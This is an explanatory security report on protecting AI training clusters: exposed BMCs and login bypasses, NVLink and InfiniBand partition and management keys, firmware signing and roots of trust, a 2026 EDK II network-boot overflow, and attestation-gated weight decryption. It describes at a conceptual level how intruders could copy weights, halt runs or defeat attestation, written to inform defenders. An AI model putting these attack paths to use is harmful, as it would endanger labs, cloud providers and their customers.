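Kerner described the new vulnerabilities as "largely unpatched" in August. runZero said it would publish technical details as each vendor's disclosure process ended, and advised operators to restrict access and watch for updates until then. Moore left out one part of his talk at a second conference, DEF CON, to give vendors more time. He had already released OOBscan, a free tool that finds vulnerable BMCs and, according to Kerner, runs the new login bypasses automatically. Defenders can use it to check their own servers, but attackers can also use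 it against servers that haven't been patched.

Some fixes may not last. Ivanov (2026), of the security company Binarly, describes how his colleagues twice bypassed Supermicro's repairs to its BMC firmware checks, leading to further fixes in September 2025 and January 2026. In July 2026, IBM's *Security Bulletin* offered a fix for a flaw in its version of OpenBMC that let users with read-only accounts become administrators. IBM did not connect that flaw with Moore's research. A fix in the shared OpenBMC code protects a company's servers only after it has been added to that company's own version and installed on them.

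### Counting the exposed controllers

Reports of Moore's research give different totals because they count different things. Kerner gives about 51,000, the number of devices on the internet that respond to IPMI. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers can be easily backdoored* gives 86,000, the number of BMCs on the internet, including those that offer only a web page or Redfish. Moore's slides give slightly lower totals for BMCs, 82,455 in one table and 83,659 in another. The tables probably come from different stages of the scan.

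Moore also analysed an anonymised sample of devices on the internal networks of organisations that use runZero. The percentages in the table below are shares of all the management devices he counted, about 125,000 on the internet and 130,000 on internal networks. Nearly all the internal devices were BMCs.

| Measure | Public internet | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|
| BMCs | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Devices that respond to IPMI | 50,945 | 72,996 |
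| Devices that give out a password hash | 23,288 (19%) | 61,817 (47%) |
| No credential needed, using flaws known before | 2,481 (2%) | 10,776 (8%) |
| No credential needed, including the new flaws | 28,785 (23%) | 38,119 (29%) |

Moore's DEF CON slides, also titled *Lights Out*, show a rise from 8% to 21% for devices on the internet and from 12% to 30% for those on internal networks. These figures include default and weak passwords, which helps explain the higher starting points. By either count, someone who can reach these devices could easily take over at least a fifth of them.

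About 22% of the devices that answered Moore's internet scan were decoys, which researchers and companies set up to attract attackers. He left them in the totals. Without them, the 23% in the table would be roughly 29%, the same as on internal networks, where the sample contained no decoys. Neither group is a random sample of the world's servers, and Moore warns that the BMCs still working on the internet may be the ones attackers have not already destroyed.

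The internal figures matter more for a dedicated cluster, because its provider will almost certainly keep its BMCs off the internet. They suggest that many operators rely on the network to protect BMCs they have not secured individually. Moore found 694 HPE controllers at 84 organisations still using their factory passwords, and only six of those controllers were on the internet. More than a third ran the last firmware HPE released for that generation, so their owners had kept the firmware up to date without changing the password.

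Lava, an Israeli security company, made a separate count that covers only IPMI. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that Lava found 36,872 devices responding to IPMI over the internet on 6 May 2026, more than 14,000 of them in the United States. In all, 24,650 of the devices gave out a password hash before login, and Lava judged that it could recover more than 30% of those passwords from common word lists or predictable factory formats. Lava relied on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, while Moore combined Shodan's results with his own IPMI scan of the whole internet, which probably explains much of why he found more devices.

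Lava also tested two BMCs at an American company that rents out bare-metal GPU servers and permits such tests. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that Lava recovered both passwords, and that both matched the format of the factory passwords Supermicro prints on labels. Every server gets a different password, but the format is so limited that eight GPUs could try all the possibilities in about an hour. Lava stopped there and reported the problem, and the provider closed the exposure the same day or soon after. Supermicro accepted that the attack was plausible and said it would consider longer passwords for future hardware. The test shows that a modern GPU provider can leave BMCs exposed in this way, but two machines are too few to show how common the problem is among GPU clouds.

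### When the management network serves several customers

A provider may rent each server to only one customer but connect many customers' BMCs to the same management network. Lava argues that an intruder who took over a single exposed BMC could therefore put several organisations at risk. Express Computer is more cautious, saying that one compromised controller could "in theory" provide a way to reach other customers. According to the published accounts, Lava did not attempt this.

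The theory is reasonable, though, because an intruder who controls one BMC can use it to send commands to any other BMC it can reach over the network. If those run the same firmware, the same flaw will probably work on them too.

To prevent this, a provider has to separate the management network from the networks that customers' programs use, as well as from the internet, and stop the BMCs from communicating with one another. Moore recommends putting each BMC on its own VLAN, a virtual network that switches keep apart from other traffic on the same cables. The provider's management servers can still send commands to every BMC.

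If all 1,152 server BMCs in a cluster share one unrestricted network, an intruder in one can try to attack the other 1,151. If the provider isolates each rack, the intruder can try only the other 17 in the same rack. If each BMC has its own network, the intruder can't attack any others directly but could still target the management servers. Those servers have to reach the whole cluster, and quite possibly other customers' machines, so separating the BMCs does little against an intruder who steals an administrator's credentials for the management servers.

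### How far this applies to the largest providers

Eclypsium's test involved IBM's bare-metal service, Lava's involved a smaller GPU company, and Moore's involved servers that anyone can buy. None of them reports testing a server inside AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. The largest providers, often called hyperscalers, design many of their own servers and can afford to write or modify the firmware.

They can also remove features they don't need. The flaws that runZero disclosed in September are in OpenBMC's handling of IPMI, so a provider that has turned IPMI off should not have them. Google and the other hyperscalers that use OpenBMC may well have done this, so their use of OpenBMC does not show whether their servers are vulnerable.

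OpenAI's GB300 servers run virtual machines, which provide further protection. Even someone with full control of OpenAI's software would normally have to break out of Azure's hypervisor to reach the BMC from inside the server. On AWS's servers, the Nitro Controller filters the management commands. Both arrangements differ from the bare-metal servers that Eclypsium tested.

The research is harder to dismiss because GPU servers often include equipment that the cloud provider did not design. Nvidia's security team examined a BMC firmware package common in modern data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working attacks, partly to check whether Nvidia's products had the same flaws. Nvidia's article about the tests shows the BMC control page of its DGX H100, an AI server. Microsoft has not said who writes the BMC firmware in its GB300 racks. If it comes from Nvidia or a server maker,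 Microsoft depends on that company for fixes, much as owners of ordinary servers do.

The following table compares what researchers have shown with what an attacker would need on a hyperscaler's cluster. The second column is an inference.

| Shown on ordinary servers | What the same attack would need on a hyperscaler's cluster |
|---|---|
| A customer's change to BMC firmware survived the return of the server | A route from the customer's virtual machine to the BMC, and no outside check of the firmware before reuse |
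| Lava recovered factory passwords at a GPU provider | Factory passwords still in use, and access to the management network |
| Moore gained administrator access without a login on some vendors' firmware | The same flawed code in the provider's version, switched on and within reach |
| Researchers read a server's main memory through its BMC | Similar access in the provider's hardware, and another step to reach the accelerators' memory |

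An outsider would therefore find it difficult to get in through a hyperscaler's BMCs. The more realistic threat is someone who already has access to the management network, such as a dishonest technician, a contractor with a compromised laptop, or a spy with a stolen administrator login. The strongest defence, isolating the network from outsiders, does not stop such a person, so security then depends on whether each BMC is individually secure and whether it can reach the others. Moore's internal figures show that ordinary organisations often neglect to secure individual BMCs. Hyperscalers probably do much better, but they publish no comparable figures.

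The research applies more directly to smaller GPU clouds, which are more likely to use standard servers and rent them as bare metal. OpenAI has contracted for capacity from one smaller provider, TensorWave, though nothing public suggests that TensorWave has these flaws. A lab that uses several clouds can ask each provider whether IPMI is on, whether one BMC can reach another, and how it checks BMC firmware after a repair. Attestation could let the lab verify part of the last answer itself, but only if the signed evidence covers the BMC's firmware as well as the server's.

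## Fabric managers: the software that configures NVLink and InfiniBand

A fabric manager controls the fast links between accelerators across a rack or a whole cluster, whereas a BMC controls one server. Those links carry the weights during training, so an intruder who controls the manager may be able to copy a model or stop a run.

Training spreads a model over many accelerators, so they have to pass pieces of the weights to one another. They also exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. A data centre's ordinary network, which carries logins, files and monitoring data, is usually too slow for this and would leave expensive chips idle much of the time.

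OpenAI's GB300 cluster therefore has two fast networks, or fabrics. NVLink connects the 72 GPUs inside each rack at a combined 130 terabytes a second, according to Buck, or about 1.8 terabytes a second for each GPU. InfiniBand connects the racks and gives each GPU 800 gigabits a second, or 0.1 terabytes. Even if the NVLink figure counts traffic in both directions, NVLink is about nine times as fast. But a single GPU's InfiniBand link could carry a one-terabyte model in ten seconds.

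### How NVLink partitions work

In Nvidia's eight-GPU HGX servers, the GPUs communicate through switch chips, which a program called Fabric Manager configures. *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement* (Denneman, 2026) explains how this works with VMware's virtualisation software. Fabric Manager defines which groups of GPUs are valid while the server is running. A virtual machine that needs four GPUs gets one of the valid groups of four and keeps those GPUs for as long as it exists.

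In the newer GB200 racks, NVLink connects all 72 GPUs into an NVLink domain. Nvidia (2025) lists three programs that control a domain: Fabric Manager, an NVLink subnet manager adapted from InfiniBand, and NMX-Controller, which takes commands from administrators. GB300 racks also have 72 GPUs and probably work in much the same way.

An administrator can divide a domain into NVLink partitions, which are unrelated to cloud partitions such as GovCloud. The management software sets routes and addresses on the GPUs so that each can access memory only on GPUs in its own partition. A GPU belongs to one partition at a time, and partitions never share a link. The software can also create a default partition in which all 72 GPUs communicate. That suits a lab that has the whole rack to itself, but on a shared rack the provider has to replace the default partition before adding a second customer.

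An NVLink partition can't extend beyond its domain, so one mistaken setting affects at most one rack. An intruder could still cause wider damage by repeating the change on other racks, since the same administrators probably manage many of them. The intruder could easily stop users' work, because changing a partition disrupts the jobs running in it. Nvidia tells administrators to pause that work before making a change.

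### How InfiniBand assigns addresses and checks keys

InfiniBand's central manager is the subnet manager. Nvidia includes it in Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), its product for running InfiniBand networks. In its security overview, Nvidia describes how the subnet manager sets up a network:

- It discovers every switch and network adapter, and reads the permanent identity number stored in each.
- It gives each device a local address.
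- It works out paths between the devices and configures the switches' routing tables.
- It keeps checking for changes, such as a server that has restarted.

Only one subnet manager is active on a network at a time, and others can stand by to replace it. On the largest clusters, one network may cover the whole machine. Lockwood, who collects Microsoft's public statements about its supercomputers, quotes Russinovich as saying a single InfiniBand domain spans tens of thousands of servers. For Azure's public clusters, Russinovich said 1,000 to 2,000 servers, but Lockwood thinks he meant GPUs.

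Every data packet carries a partition key (P_Key), which limits which devices may communicate. The manager gives each adapter a table of the keys it may use, and the receiving adapter discards any packet whose key doesn't match one in its table. Switches can make the same check. Fifteen of the key's 16 bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit marks the device as a full or limited member. Two members of a partition can communicate unless both are limited.

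Management keys (M_Keys) limit who may reconfigure the network. An adapter or switch accepts a change to its settings only if the command includes the right key. Otherwise it drops the command and can alert the manager.

Neither kind of key encrypts data, as Nvidia acknowledges in *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*. The article claims that the hardware enforces the keys even against someone with full control of a server, and that impersonating another device is "nearly impossible". But Nvidia's security overview warns that a compromised adapter could report a false identity, and suggests giving the manager a file that lists every device and connection. The article also favours InfiniBand's partitions over Ethernet's VLANs, calling VLANs "software constructs", but Ethernet switches normally enforce VLANs in hardware too.

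Much of the protection depends on the operator's configuration. An example in Nvidia's switch manual makes every device a full member of the default partition, which lets them all communicate. In its security guidelines, Nvidia recommends making servers limited members instead, giving each customer a separate partition, listing the devices that may act as subnet manager, and replacing management keys every 24 hours.

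The manager's configuration file can be as sensitive as a signing key. According to Nvidia's UFM manual, one option has the manager calculate each port's management key from the port's identity number and a single key in that file. Anyone who copied the file could probably calculate every port's key. The operator can avoid this by having the manager generate random keys.

Nvidia's design also gives up some security for reliability. A device that receives a wrong management key reports it and waits for the manager to respond. If the manager doesn't respond within a set time (Nvidia recommends 60 seconds), the key stops protecting the device. This lets a new manager take over after a crash, but the key reliably protects the network only while a manager is running.

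### Two groups of machines on one fabric

Suppose a lab has 1,000 servers on an InfiniBand fabric and another customer has 200. The provider makes the lab's servers full members of partition 10 and the other customer's servers full members of partition 20. All 1,200 are also limited members of the default partition, so in that partition they can communicate with the manager but not with one another.

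If a program on one of the 200 servers tries to contact the lab, its packets carry key 20 or the default key. The lab's adapters discard both kinds. The program can't use key 10, because it can choose only from the keys in the table that the manager wrote into its server's adapter.

Suppose an intruder takes over the manager and adds one of the 200 servers to partition 10. Nvidia's switch-based manager applies each change immediately unless an administrator has set it to save them up. The added server can then exchange packets with all 1,000 of the lab's servers, but that alone doesn't let it read their memory. InfiniBand allows one server to read another's memory directly only after the target's adapter checks a separate memory key, which the two sides agree on when they connect. The intruder would also need a flaw in the lab's software, or a program that trusts every machine in its partition.

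An intruder who also controlled a switch could instead reroute the lab's traffic through that switch and copy it. The intruder could not read the copied traffic if the lab's servers encrypted everything they sent, using keys that the manager and switches did not have. The table assumes that kind of encryption, with a check that rejects forged packets.

| Change to the manager's configuration | Without encryption | With encryption |
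|---|---|---|
| Add an outsider's server to the lab's partition | It can try to connect to the lab's programs | The lab's servers reject its packets |
| Route the lab's traffic through a switch the intruder controls | The intruder can copy weights and gradients | The copies are unreadable, but show how much data moves and when |
| Remove the lab's servers from their partition | The job stops | The job stops |

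Encrypting traffic at these speeds is demanding, and Nvidia presents InfiniBand's keys as a way to avoid that overhead. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have said whether the GB300 cluster encrypts its InfiniBand traffic.

### Who operates the manager

When customers rent virtual machines, the provider usually operates the fabric managers. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AF)* describes one of Nvidia's designs, in which a small privileged virtual machine on each server configures the NVLink switches. Customers' virtual machines get GPUs but can't see the switches. OpenAI's GB300 cluster runs virtual machines, so Microsoft probably operates the cluster's NVLink and InfiniBand managers.

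Some customers run Fabric Manager themselves. Vulners' *Important* (2026) shows that Amazon Linux, an operating system AWS offers its customers, includes a Fabric Manager package. Those customers presumably rent all of a server's GPUs, so nobody else depends on their settings.

On bare metal, the customer could use its administrator rights to try to impersonate the subnet manager, which the provider controls. To prevent this, Nvidia offers a setting in the adapter's firmware that blocks management packets to and from the server. Another setting stops the customer from removing the block.

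If one AI lab rents a whole building, either the lab or the provider could run the fabric manager. If the lab ran it, the lab would control the partitions and routes and have its own record of changes. The provider's technicians would still repair the switches and might be able to reach them through the switches' BMCs. OpenAI's engineers probably help run its MRC networks.

A lab is most likely to share a fabric on an ordinary public cluster, where the provider divides one network among several tenants. A supercomputer built for one lab may have no other tenant, although Microsoft's own AI team also uses Fairwater. Even with a single tenant, the provider's monitoring staff may see how much data each port carries, which reveals something about the job.

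### Flaws in Nvidia's management software

In 2026, Nvidia disclosed at least nine security flaws in UFM and in NVOS, the operating system on its NVLink and InfiniBand switches.

| Software | Published in 2026 | Class of flaw | What an attacker needs | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVOS | 24 February | Unauthorised commands (three flaws) | An ordinary account | 8.0, 8.0 and 7.3, all High |
| NVOS | 18 August | Unintended second way to log in | A default password that nobody replaced | 7.1, High |
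| UFM | 25 August | Improper authentication in the web interface | Unclear | 8.8, High |
| UFM | 25 August | Code injection | An ordinary account | 8.0, High |
| UFM | 25 August | Command injection (two flaws) | An administrator account | 6.8 each, Medium |
| UFM | 25 August | Built-in cryptographic key | Access to the manager's own system | 5.1, Medium |

The flaw in UFM's web interface is the most worrying. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) refers to an "authenticated user", but its score is based on an attacker with no privileges. If the score is right, anyone who could reach the web interface might have been able to take over the manager. NVD's *CVE-2024-0130 Detail* records a similar weakness in UFM two years earlier, an authentication flaw that attackers could reach through the management interface.

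Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24169* describes a code injection flaw that could let an account with few privileges take control of the manager. The flaw in Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24167* gives an attacker less, because exploiting it requires an administrator account, which can already reconfigure the fabric. To exploit any of the three flaws, an outsider would first have to get onto a network close to the manager, so isolating the management network helps here, as it does with BMCs.

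The NVOS flaws affect equipment of the kind OpenAI uses. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-33179* lists both GB300 racks and Quantum-X800, the type of InfiniBand switch in OpenAI's cluster. The page does not show which version of NVOS Microsoft was running or how quickly Microsoft updated it. The August login flaw is easier to avoid. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24185* (2026), it matters only if an operator has ignored Nvidia's advice to replace the default password.

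Nvidia does not appear to have published a flaw in Fabric Manager's own code in 2025 or 2026. Amazon released an "important" update to its Fabric Manager package in February 2026, but the flaw was in an Nvidia kernel module, which runs inside the server's operating system. Similarly, Vulners' *Important* concerns an NVLink package but describes a 2025 flaw in Nvidia's display driver.

No attack on the fabric of a working AI cluster appears to have been reported publicly. GCVE (2026) reproduces a CISA assessment that found no exploitation of one of the February flaws, but CISA completed the assessment only two days after Nvidia published the flaw. A provider that discovered such an attack might also keep it private.

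### Ethernet and AWS's links

Ethernet has no subnet manager for an intruder to take over, because the switches (or, with MRC, the servers' network cards) choose the routes. But providers normally distribute switch and server settings from central systems, and someone who controlled those systems could do much the same damage.

Ethernet switches have software flaws too. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists two high-severity flaws in Cumulus Linux, Nvidia's operating system for these switches. One is in the code that reads messages about link status from neighbouring devices, so an attacker might be able to exploit it from a server connected to the switch.

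AWS encrypts all traffic on EFA, the network between Rainier's UltraServers, so an intruder who diverted it through another switch would get unreadable data. But AWS operates both the encryption and the network rules, so a lab would be better protected against AWS itself if the traffic were encrypted with the lab's own keys. It is less clear which software configures NeuronLink, or whether that software could divide an UltraServer's 64 chips between customers.

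## Signed firmware and hardware roots of trust: the 2026 EDK II flaw as a test

Firmware makes InfiniBand adapters discard other customers' packets and BMCs reject unauthorized logins. Anyone who can replace that firmware can remove these protections. Server makers and cloud providers therefore sign firmware and build servers with a root of trust that rejects any firmware without a valid signature.

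In October 2026, the open-source community TianoCore disclosed a flaw in EDK II, the code on which most makers of server firmware build. Signing can't stop an attacker from exploiting the flaw, because it is in code that the makers themselves approved and signed, so the attacker doesn't have to replace any firmware.

### From source code to a running server

An update to a server's UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) firmware changes the code that starts the hardware on the main board and then loads the operating system.

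The update begins as source code from several companies. Binarly's *Attacking (pre)EFI Ecosystem*, an article from about 2021, estimates that the hardware maker typically writes 5–7% of it. The rest comes from Intel or AMD and from specialist firmware suppliers such as AMI, Phoenix and Insyde. The maker's build system compiles everything into one file, called an image.

Next, a signing system calculates the image's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image, and signs the hash with a private key. A large cloud provider that designs its own servers usually controls this step. The provider's update service then distributes the image, ideally to a few servers first.

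Each server's root of trust holds the matching public key, or a hash of it, in memory that nobody can rewrite. It recalculates the image's hash and checks the signature. If both are correct, the server installs the image in its flash memory. Some designs check only before installation, while stronger ones also check every time the server starts.

At the next start, the firmware measures the software that follows. Each program calculates the hash of the next one before running it, and passes the result to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements in registers. Software can't set a register to a value of its choice. It can only extend the register, which works like this for two programs with hashes A and B:

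- R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ A)
- R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ B)

R₀ is the starting value, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. A different program or order gives a different R₂, and an intruder has no practical way to find a further measurement that restores the expected value. The registers normally return to their starting values only when the server restarts.

The last step is attestation. A checking service sends the TPM a random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The TPM signs that number together with its register values. The service compares those values with the ones it expects, then decides whether the server may join the cluster.

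A lab with a dedicated cluster has its own copy of the root of trust in every server, but it shares most of the other stages.

| Stage | What often serves the whole fleet | What one failure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Common source code and one build system | Put the same flaw or hidden code in every server of a model |
| Signing | One key for a product line | Let an intruder's firmware pass as genuine |
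| Distribution | The provider's update service | Stop many servers with one bad release |
| Check on the server | The same chip design and public key | Repeat a design flaw on every server |
| Attestation | One checking service and one list of approved firmware | Admit altered servers, or shut out good ones |

In the 2024 PKfail case, researchers found that hundreds of device models from competing manufacturers trusted the same AMI test key, whose private half had leaked.

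### What a valid signature shows

A signature shows that somebody with the key approved exactly this image, but not how carefully they examined it. Matrosov and Pagani (2026), in *Broken Trust*, counted about 7.1 million lines of C code in a laptop's UEFI firmware and 8.9 million in a BMC's, compared with 6.5 million in a Linux kernel with default settings. A server's UEFI firmware is unlikely to be much smaller than the laptop's, and no company is going to read that much code before each release.

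A signature also stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the signed firmware. An intruder with access to the update system could therefore install an old, vulnerable version that the maker signed. Engineers call this a rollback attack.

To prevent rollback, the maker gives each release a security version number, and the server stores the lowest number it will accept. That minimum can only go up. Many chips keep it in fuses, which change permanently when the chip sends enough current through them. Suppose version 7 fixes a flaw in version 6. Once version 7 has run well for a while, the operator raises the minimum to 7, and the root of trust then rejects version 6 even though its signature is valid. Until the operator does this, the server still accepts version 6, so releasing the fix doesn't by itself prevent rollback.

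Operators have a good reason to wait, because a fix can break something else. In November 2025, Ubuntu withdrew its fixes for two flaws in its EDK II package after the update caused a fault in network boot (*edk2 regression*, 2025). A provider that had already raised the minimum firmware version in thousands of servers' fuses could not have gone back to the old code as Ubuntu did.

Version numbers work less well when one authority signs programs for many companies. Secure Boot, the UEFI feature that checks the signatures of the software that starts the operating system, relies instead on a list of banned programs. According to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, several vulnerable startup programs remained trusted because nobody had put them on Microsoft's list, so even fully updated computers would still run them. CERT/CC's *A Vulnerability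 in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass* (2025) describes a related case in which Microsoft's UEFI certificate authority had signed two flawed programs that could disable Secure Boot's checks.

### Titan, Cerberus and Caliptra

Google's Titan chip, announced in 2017, sits between a server's flash memory and the component that starts first, such as the BMC. It keeps the rest of the server from starting while it tests itself and checks the signature on the boot firmware. Google also gives each Titan a unique identity during manufacture and records it, so that Google's other systems can verify which server they are communicating with.

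Microsoft introduced Cerberus in the same year through the Open Compute Project, where companies share data centre hardware designs. A Cerberus controller also guards the flash memory. It compares the firmware with a signed list of permitted versions and can block unauthorised changes while the server is running. It can also check smaller roots of trust in parts such as network cards. On Azure, a Microsoft service checks a server's evidence before allowing it to handle customers' work.

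In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced Caliptra, an open-source root of trust. Manufacturers build it into a processor or accelerator as a block of circuits, rather than adding a separate chip. This makes physical attacks harder because there are no exposed wires between the root of trust and the chip it protects. Caliptra checks its own firmware, keeps measurements of the chip's other firmware, and signs them with a key unique to that chip.

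| Design | What it checks | Who holds the firmware signing keys | What a customer can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | The server's boot firmware | Google | Very little directly, since Titan reports to Google's systems |
| Cerberus | Firmware in flash, and evidence from other parts | Microsoft, on Azure | The published specification, but normally not the evidence from a particular server |
| Caliptra | Its own firmware, with measurements of other firmware on the chip | The chip maker, and optionally the operator as well | The published design, and the chip's signed evidence if the provider passes it on |

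AWS's Nitro security chip and controller do a similar job, and AWS holds the keys. Customers of all three clouds can get signed evidence about their own virtual machines, but the provider also supplies the TPM in each virtual machine.

Caliptra offers a lab the most in principle, because the lab could check evidence from the accelerator itself. Its design is open, but a customer can't easily confirm that a finished chip contains the published circuits. All three designs would accept the flawed EDK II code, because the right company had signed it.

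### A sixteen-year-old mistake in network boot

EDK II is TianoCore's implementation of the UEFI standard, and other companies adapt it for their own products. AMI, Insyde and Phoenix use it extensively, according to Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026). Microsoft also uses it extensively, and its hardened version, Project Mu, includes the flawed component.

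The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is in the driver for network boot, which lets a server start from a program it fetches over the local network, even if its disk is empty. Quarkslab's *PixieFAIL* describes the method as popular in data centres and high-performance computing, where it saves technicians from installing an operating system on each machine by hand. Microsoft's 2016 diagram shows Azure's fabric controller starting empty servers over the network. Microsoft has not said whether Azure's current servers boot this way with a vulnerable version of Project Mu.

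Matrosov, who had by then joined Anthropic, and Dan Holmes of Google found that the driver doesn't properly limit how much data it copies from certain network error messages, so surplus data can overwrite neighbouring memory. TianoCore rated the severity of this buffer overflow 9.5 out of 10. An attacker could crash a server as it starts or, with detailed knowledge of its firmware, run code at the processor's highest level of privilege.

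IlSoftware.it's *UEFI, falla nel PXE nascosta per 16 anni* lists three conditions for an attack: the server's firmware must contain the flawed driver, the server must be starting over the network, and the attacker's message must reach it during that short period. Firewalls and separate networks can block the message. A customer's program inside a virtual machine should therefore have no route to a well-isolated provisioning network, but an intruder already on the management side might.

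TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* cites Jesse Michael of Eclypsium, who says that an attacker has to adapt the attack to each model, firmware version and configuration. This is an obstacle in a company with many kinds of server, but a much smaller one on a dedicated cluster, where thousands of identical servers probably run the same firmware version. On a cluster as large as Rainier, dozens of machines may also restart after repairs every day, and any that start over the network are briefly exposed.

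Quarkslab had already found nine vulnerabilities, known together as PixieFail, in the same part of EDK II, its network code. According to TecnoAndroid, that discovery led to several projects that tested EDK II automatically with malformed data, but they evidently missed this mistake.

### How the early publication happened

Matrosov and Holmes had arranged to keep the flaw private until January 2027 so that manufacturers could prepare updates. But in September 2026, AMI posted a proposed repair publicly on GitHub, and anyone who read it could see which lines were wrong. TianoCore added the repair to EDK II on 15 October and published its advisory a week later, according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*. The reports don't explain why AMI published early. It may have been a mistake in a project where engineers normally discuss repairs in the open.

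The repair is a simple code change that doesn't require anyone to replace a key or ban an old program. But a server owner can't install TianoCore's corrected code directly, because the signature check that keeps out an intruder's firmware also rejects any other image the server's maker hasn't signed. As with BMC firmware, the supplier first has to add the repair to its product, and each server maker then has to build, test, sign and release an update for each model.

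Binarly estimated in about 2021 that this process usually takes six to eight months from the first report of a flaw and sometimes more than twelve. The company sells firmware-security products, but recent cases suggest that its estimate is reasonable. AMI learned of a different UEFI flaw on 8 April 2026. The server maker GIGABYTE told CERT/CC that it was adding AMI's fix to its own firmware and planned to release it before 14 July. Cisco made its statement on a variant of the flaw on 7 September, five months after AMI was notified (Sarvepalli, 2026). Dell's *DSA-2026-150*, an update for yet another EDK II flaw, covers only its Precision Rack computers.

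Network equipment has the same problem. ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026) summarises an Eclypsium report on 38 notices in which manufacturers announced fixes for flaws that attackers were already using. In 33 of them, the flaw was in code the manufacturer had included from another project.

If the EDK II repair takes six to eight months from September, many servers will get it between March and May 2027. The largest cloud providers may be faster because they control more of their firmware. Google, whose employee helped find the flaw, had the opportunity to protect its own servers before publication.

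At the end of October 2026, the position was as follows:

- TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reported no known attacks. The summary of Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, refers to an exploit "in circulation", but he seems to use "exploit" for the flaw itself and describes no attack.
- Intel had found no affected product among those it still supports, though it noted that makers of main boards may have added the component themselves. Arm said the flaw did not directly affect its products.
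- AMD, AMI, Phoenix, Microsoft and Amazon had not answered questions from Ars Technica, the news site that first reported the story in detail.
- Hetzner, a hosting company, was investigating its own equipment. Clubic reports that it advised customers not to restart machines that use network boot.

Nobody had published a complete list of affected servers. *Критическая 9,5-балльная уязвимость в UEFI ставит под удар большинство серверов планеты* (31 October 2026) predicted that the updates would take months and recommended turning off network boot in the meantime. Turning it off is easy for a company whose servers start from their own disks but much harder for a provider that uses network boot to reinstall broken servers. Some servers will probably never get the updates because their makers no longer support them.

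### Which checks the EDK II flaw defeats

The flaw leaves the signing keys and the root of trust intact. The flash memory still contains the maker's genuine firmware, so Titan or Cerberus would detect no change. The attacker's code exists only in the server's working memory and runs once, as Infobae explains, but it can install something more permanent before it disappears. TechRadar warns that reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk would not remove such an infection. That would be true only if the attacker also altered the firmware, which a root of trust that checks the flash at every start should detect.

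Secure Boot fails because the attacker gains control of the firmware before the operating system check and can then skip that check.

Attestation fails less obviously. The TPM keeps a true record of what the firmware measured before the attack, and the attacker can't erase it, but later measurements come from software the attacker controls. That software can submit the hash of an approved operating system and start a different one. The TPM then signs registers that match the expected values, and the checking service accepts the server. Infobae reports that attacks using the flaw can get past remote attestation in general, while IlSoftware.it says more cautiously that TPM measurements aren't guaranteed to detect a temporary change in memory. A TPM may also release a disk's encryption key when its registers hold the expected values, and Moore, who now leads research at the security company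 Dragos, thinks an attacker could use the flaw to break disk encryption this way.

Stopping the work is the easiest of the four harms to cause. A server already training is safe, but a whole cluster may restart at once after a power failure. Reading the weights takes longer, because a server just starting has none in memory. The intruder would have to stay hidden until the server rejoined the cluster and received the lab's files and keys.

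### Supermicro's faulty signature checks

A signature check that was working correctly accepted firmware containing the EDK II flaw. On some Supermicro servers, the check was faulty and accepted altered BMC firmware.

Researchers at Nvidia found the first of these flaws, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro disclosed it in January 2025. Before installing an update, the server was supposed to confirm that the firmware image matched its signature. But it relied on information inside the image to decide which parts to check, and it didn't protect that information well enough, so an attacker could make an altered image pass as genuine without stealing Supermicro's signing key.

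Supermicro added restrictions, but Ivanov's colleagues found a way around them (CVE-2025-7937). They also found a similar flaw (CVE-2025-6198) in a check within Supermicro's hardware root of trust for BMCs. Supermicro has since released fixes for both. The root of trust was supposed to protect the BMC even if its ordinary software failed, but it depended on similar logic and was defeated by a similar mistake.

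An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC to use these flaws. On a well-run cluster, this requirement excludes most outsiders, though Moore's 2026 login flaws provide that access on some manufacturers' equipment. The attacker could then install firmware that survives reinstalling the operating system. An attacker using the EDK II flaw, by contrast, has to repeat the attack after each restart unless they have left something else behind.

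A separate chip that the BMC doesn't control would still detect altered firmware if it hashed the entire flash memory, because the hash wouldn't match the expected value. But if the chip used the same unreliable information as the first check to choose what to hash, it would make the same error. A lab should therefore ask a provider whether it has a second check and how that check differs from the first.

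### Giving the keys only to approved machines

Attestation protects weights when a lab makes it a condition for releasing the decryption key. Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, described this approach in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The paper is about inference and covers protecting users' data as well as weights.

The scheme works much like the one AWS offers, in which a key service releases a decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. In the paper's design, the approved software runs in a protected environment on the server. The key service encrypts the key to the weights so that only that environment can decrypt it, and the environment then decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

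As with attestation on Azure, this works only if an intruder in the provider's systems can't change the list of approved versions or the rules for releasing keys, so the lab has to control both.

The paper discusses accelerators with and without built-in confidential computing. Nvidia's data centre GPUs have had it since the H100. They can provide signed evidence of their firmware and accept encrypted data from the protected environment. An accelerator without these functions can't provide evidence of what it is running, so a trusted program on the server's main processor has to control what enters and leaves it. That program can refuse to load unapproved code onto the accelerator, but it can't stop someone with physical access from reading unencrypted data in the accelerator's memory or on its connections. AWS has not published enough about Trainium2 to show which description fits it better.

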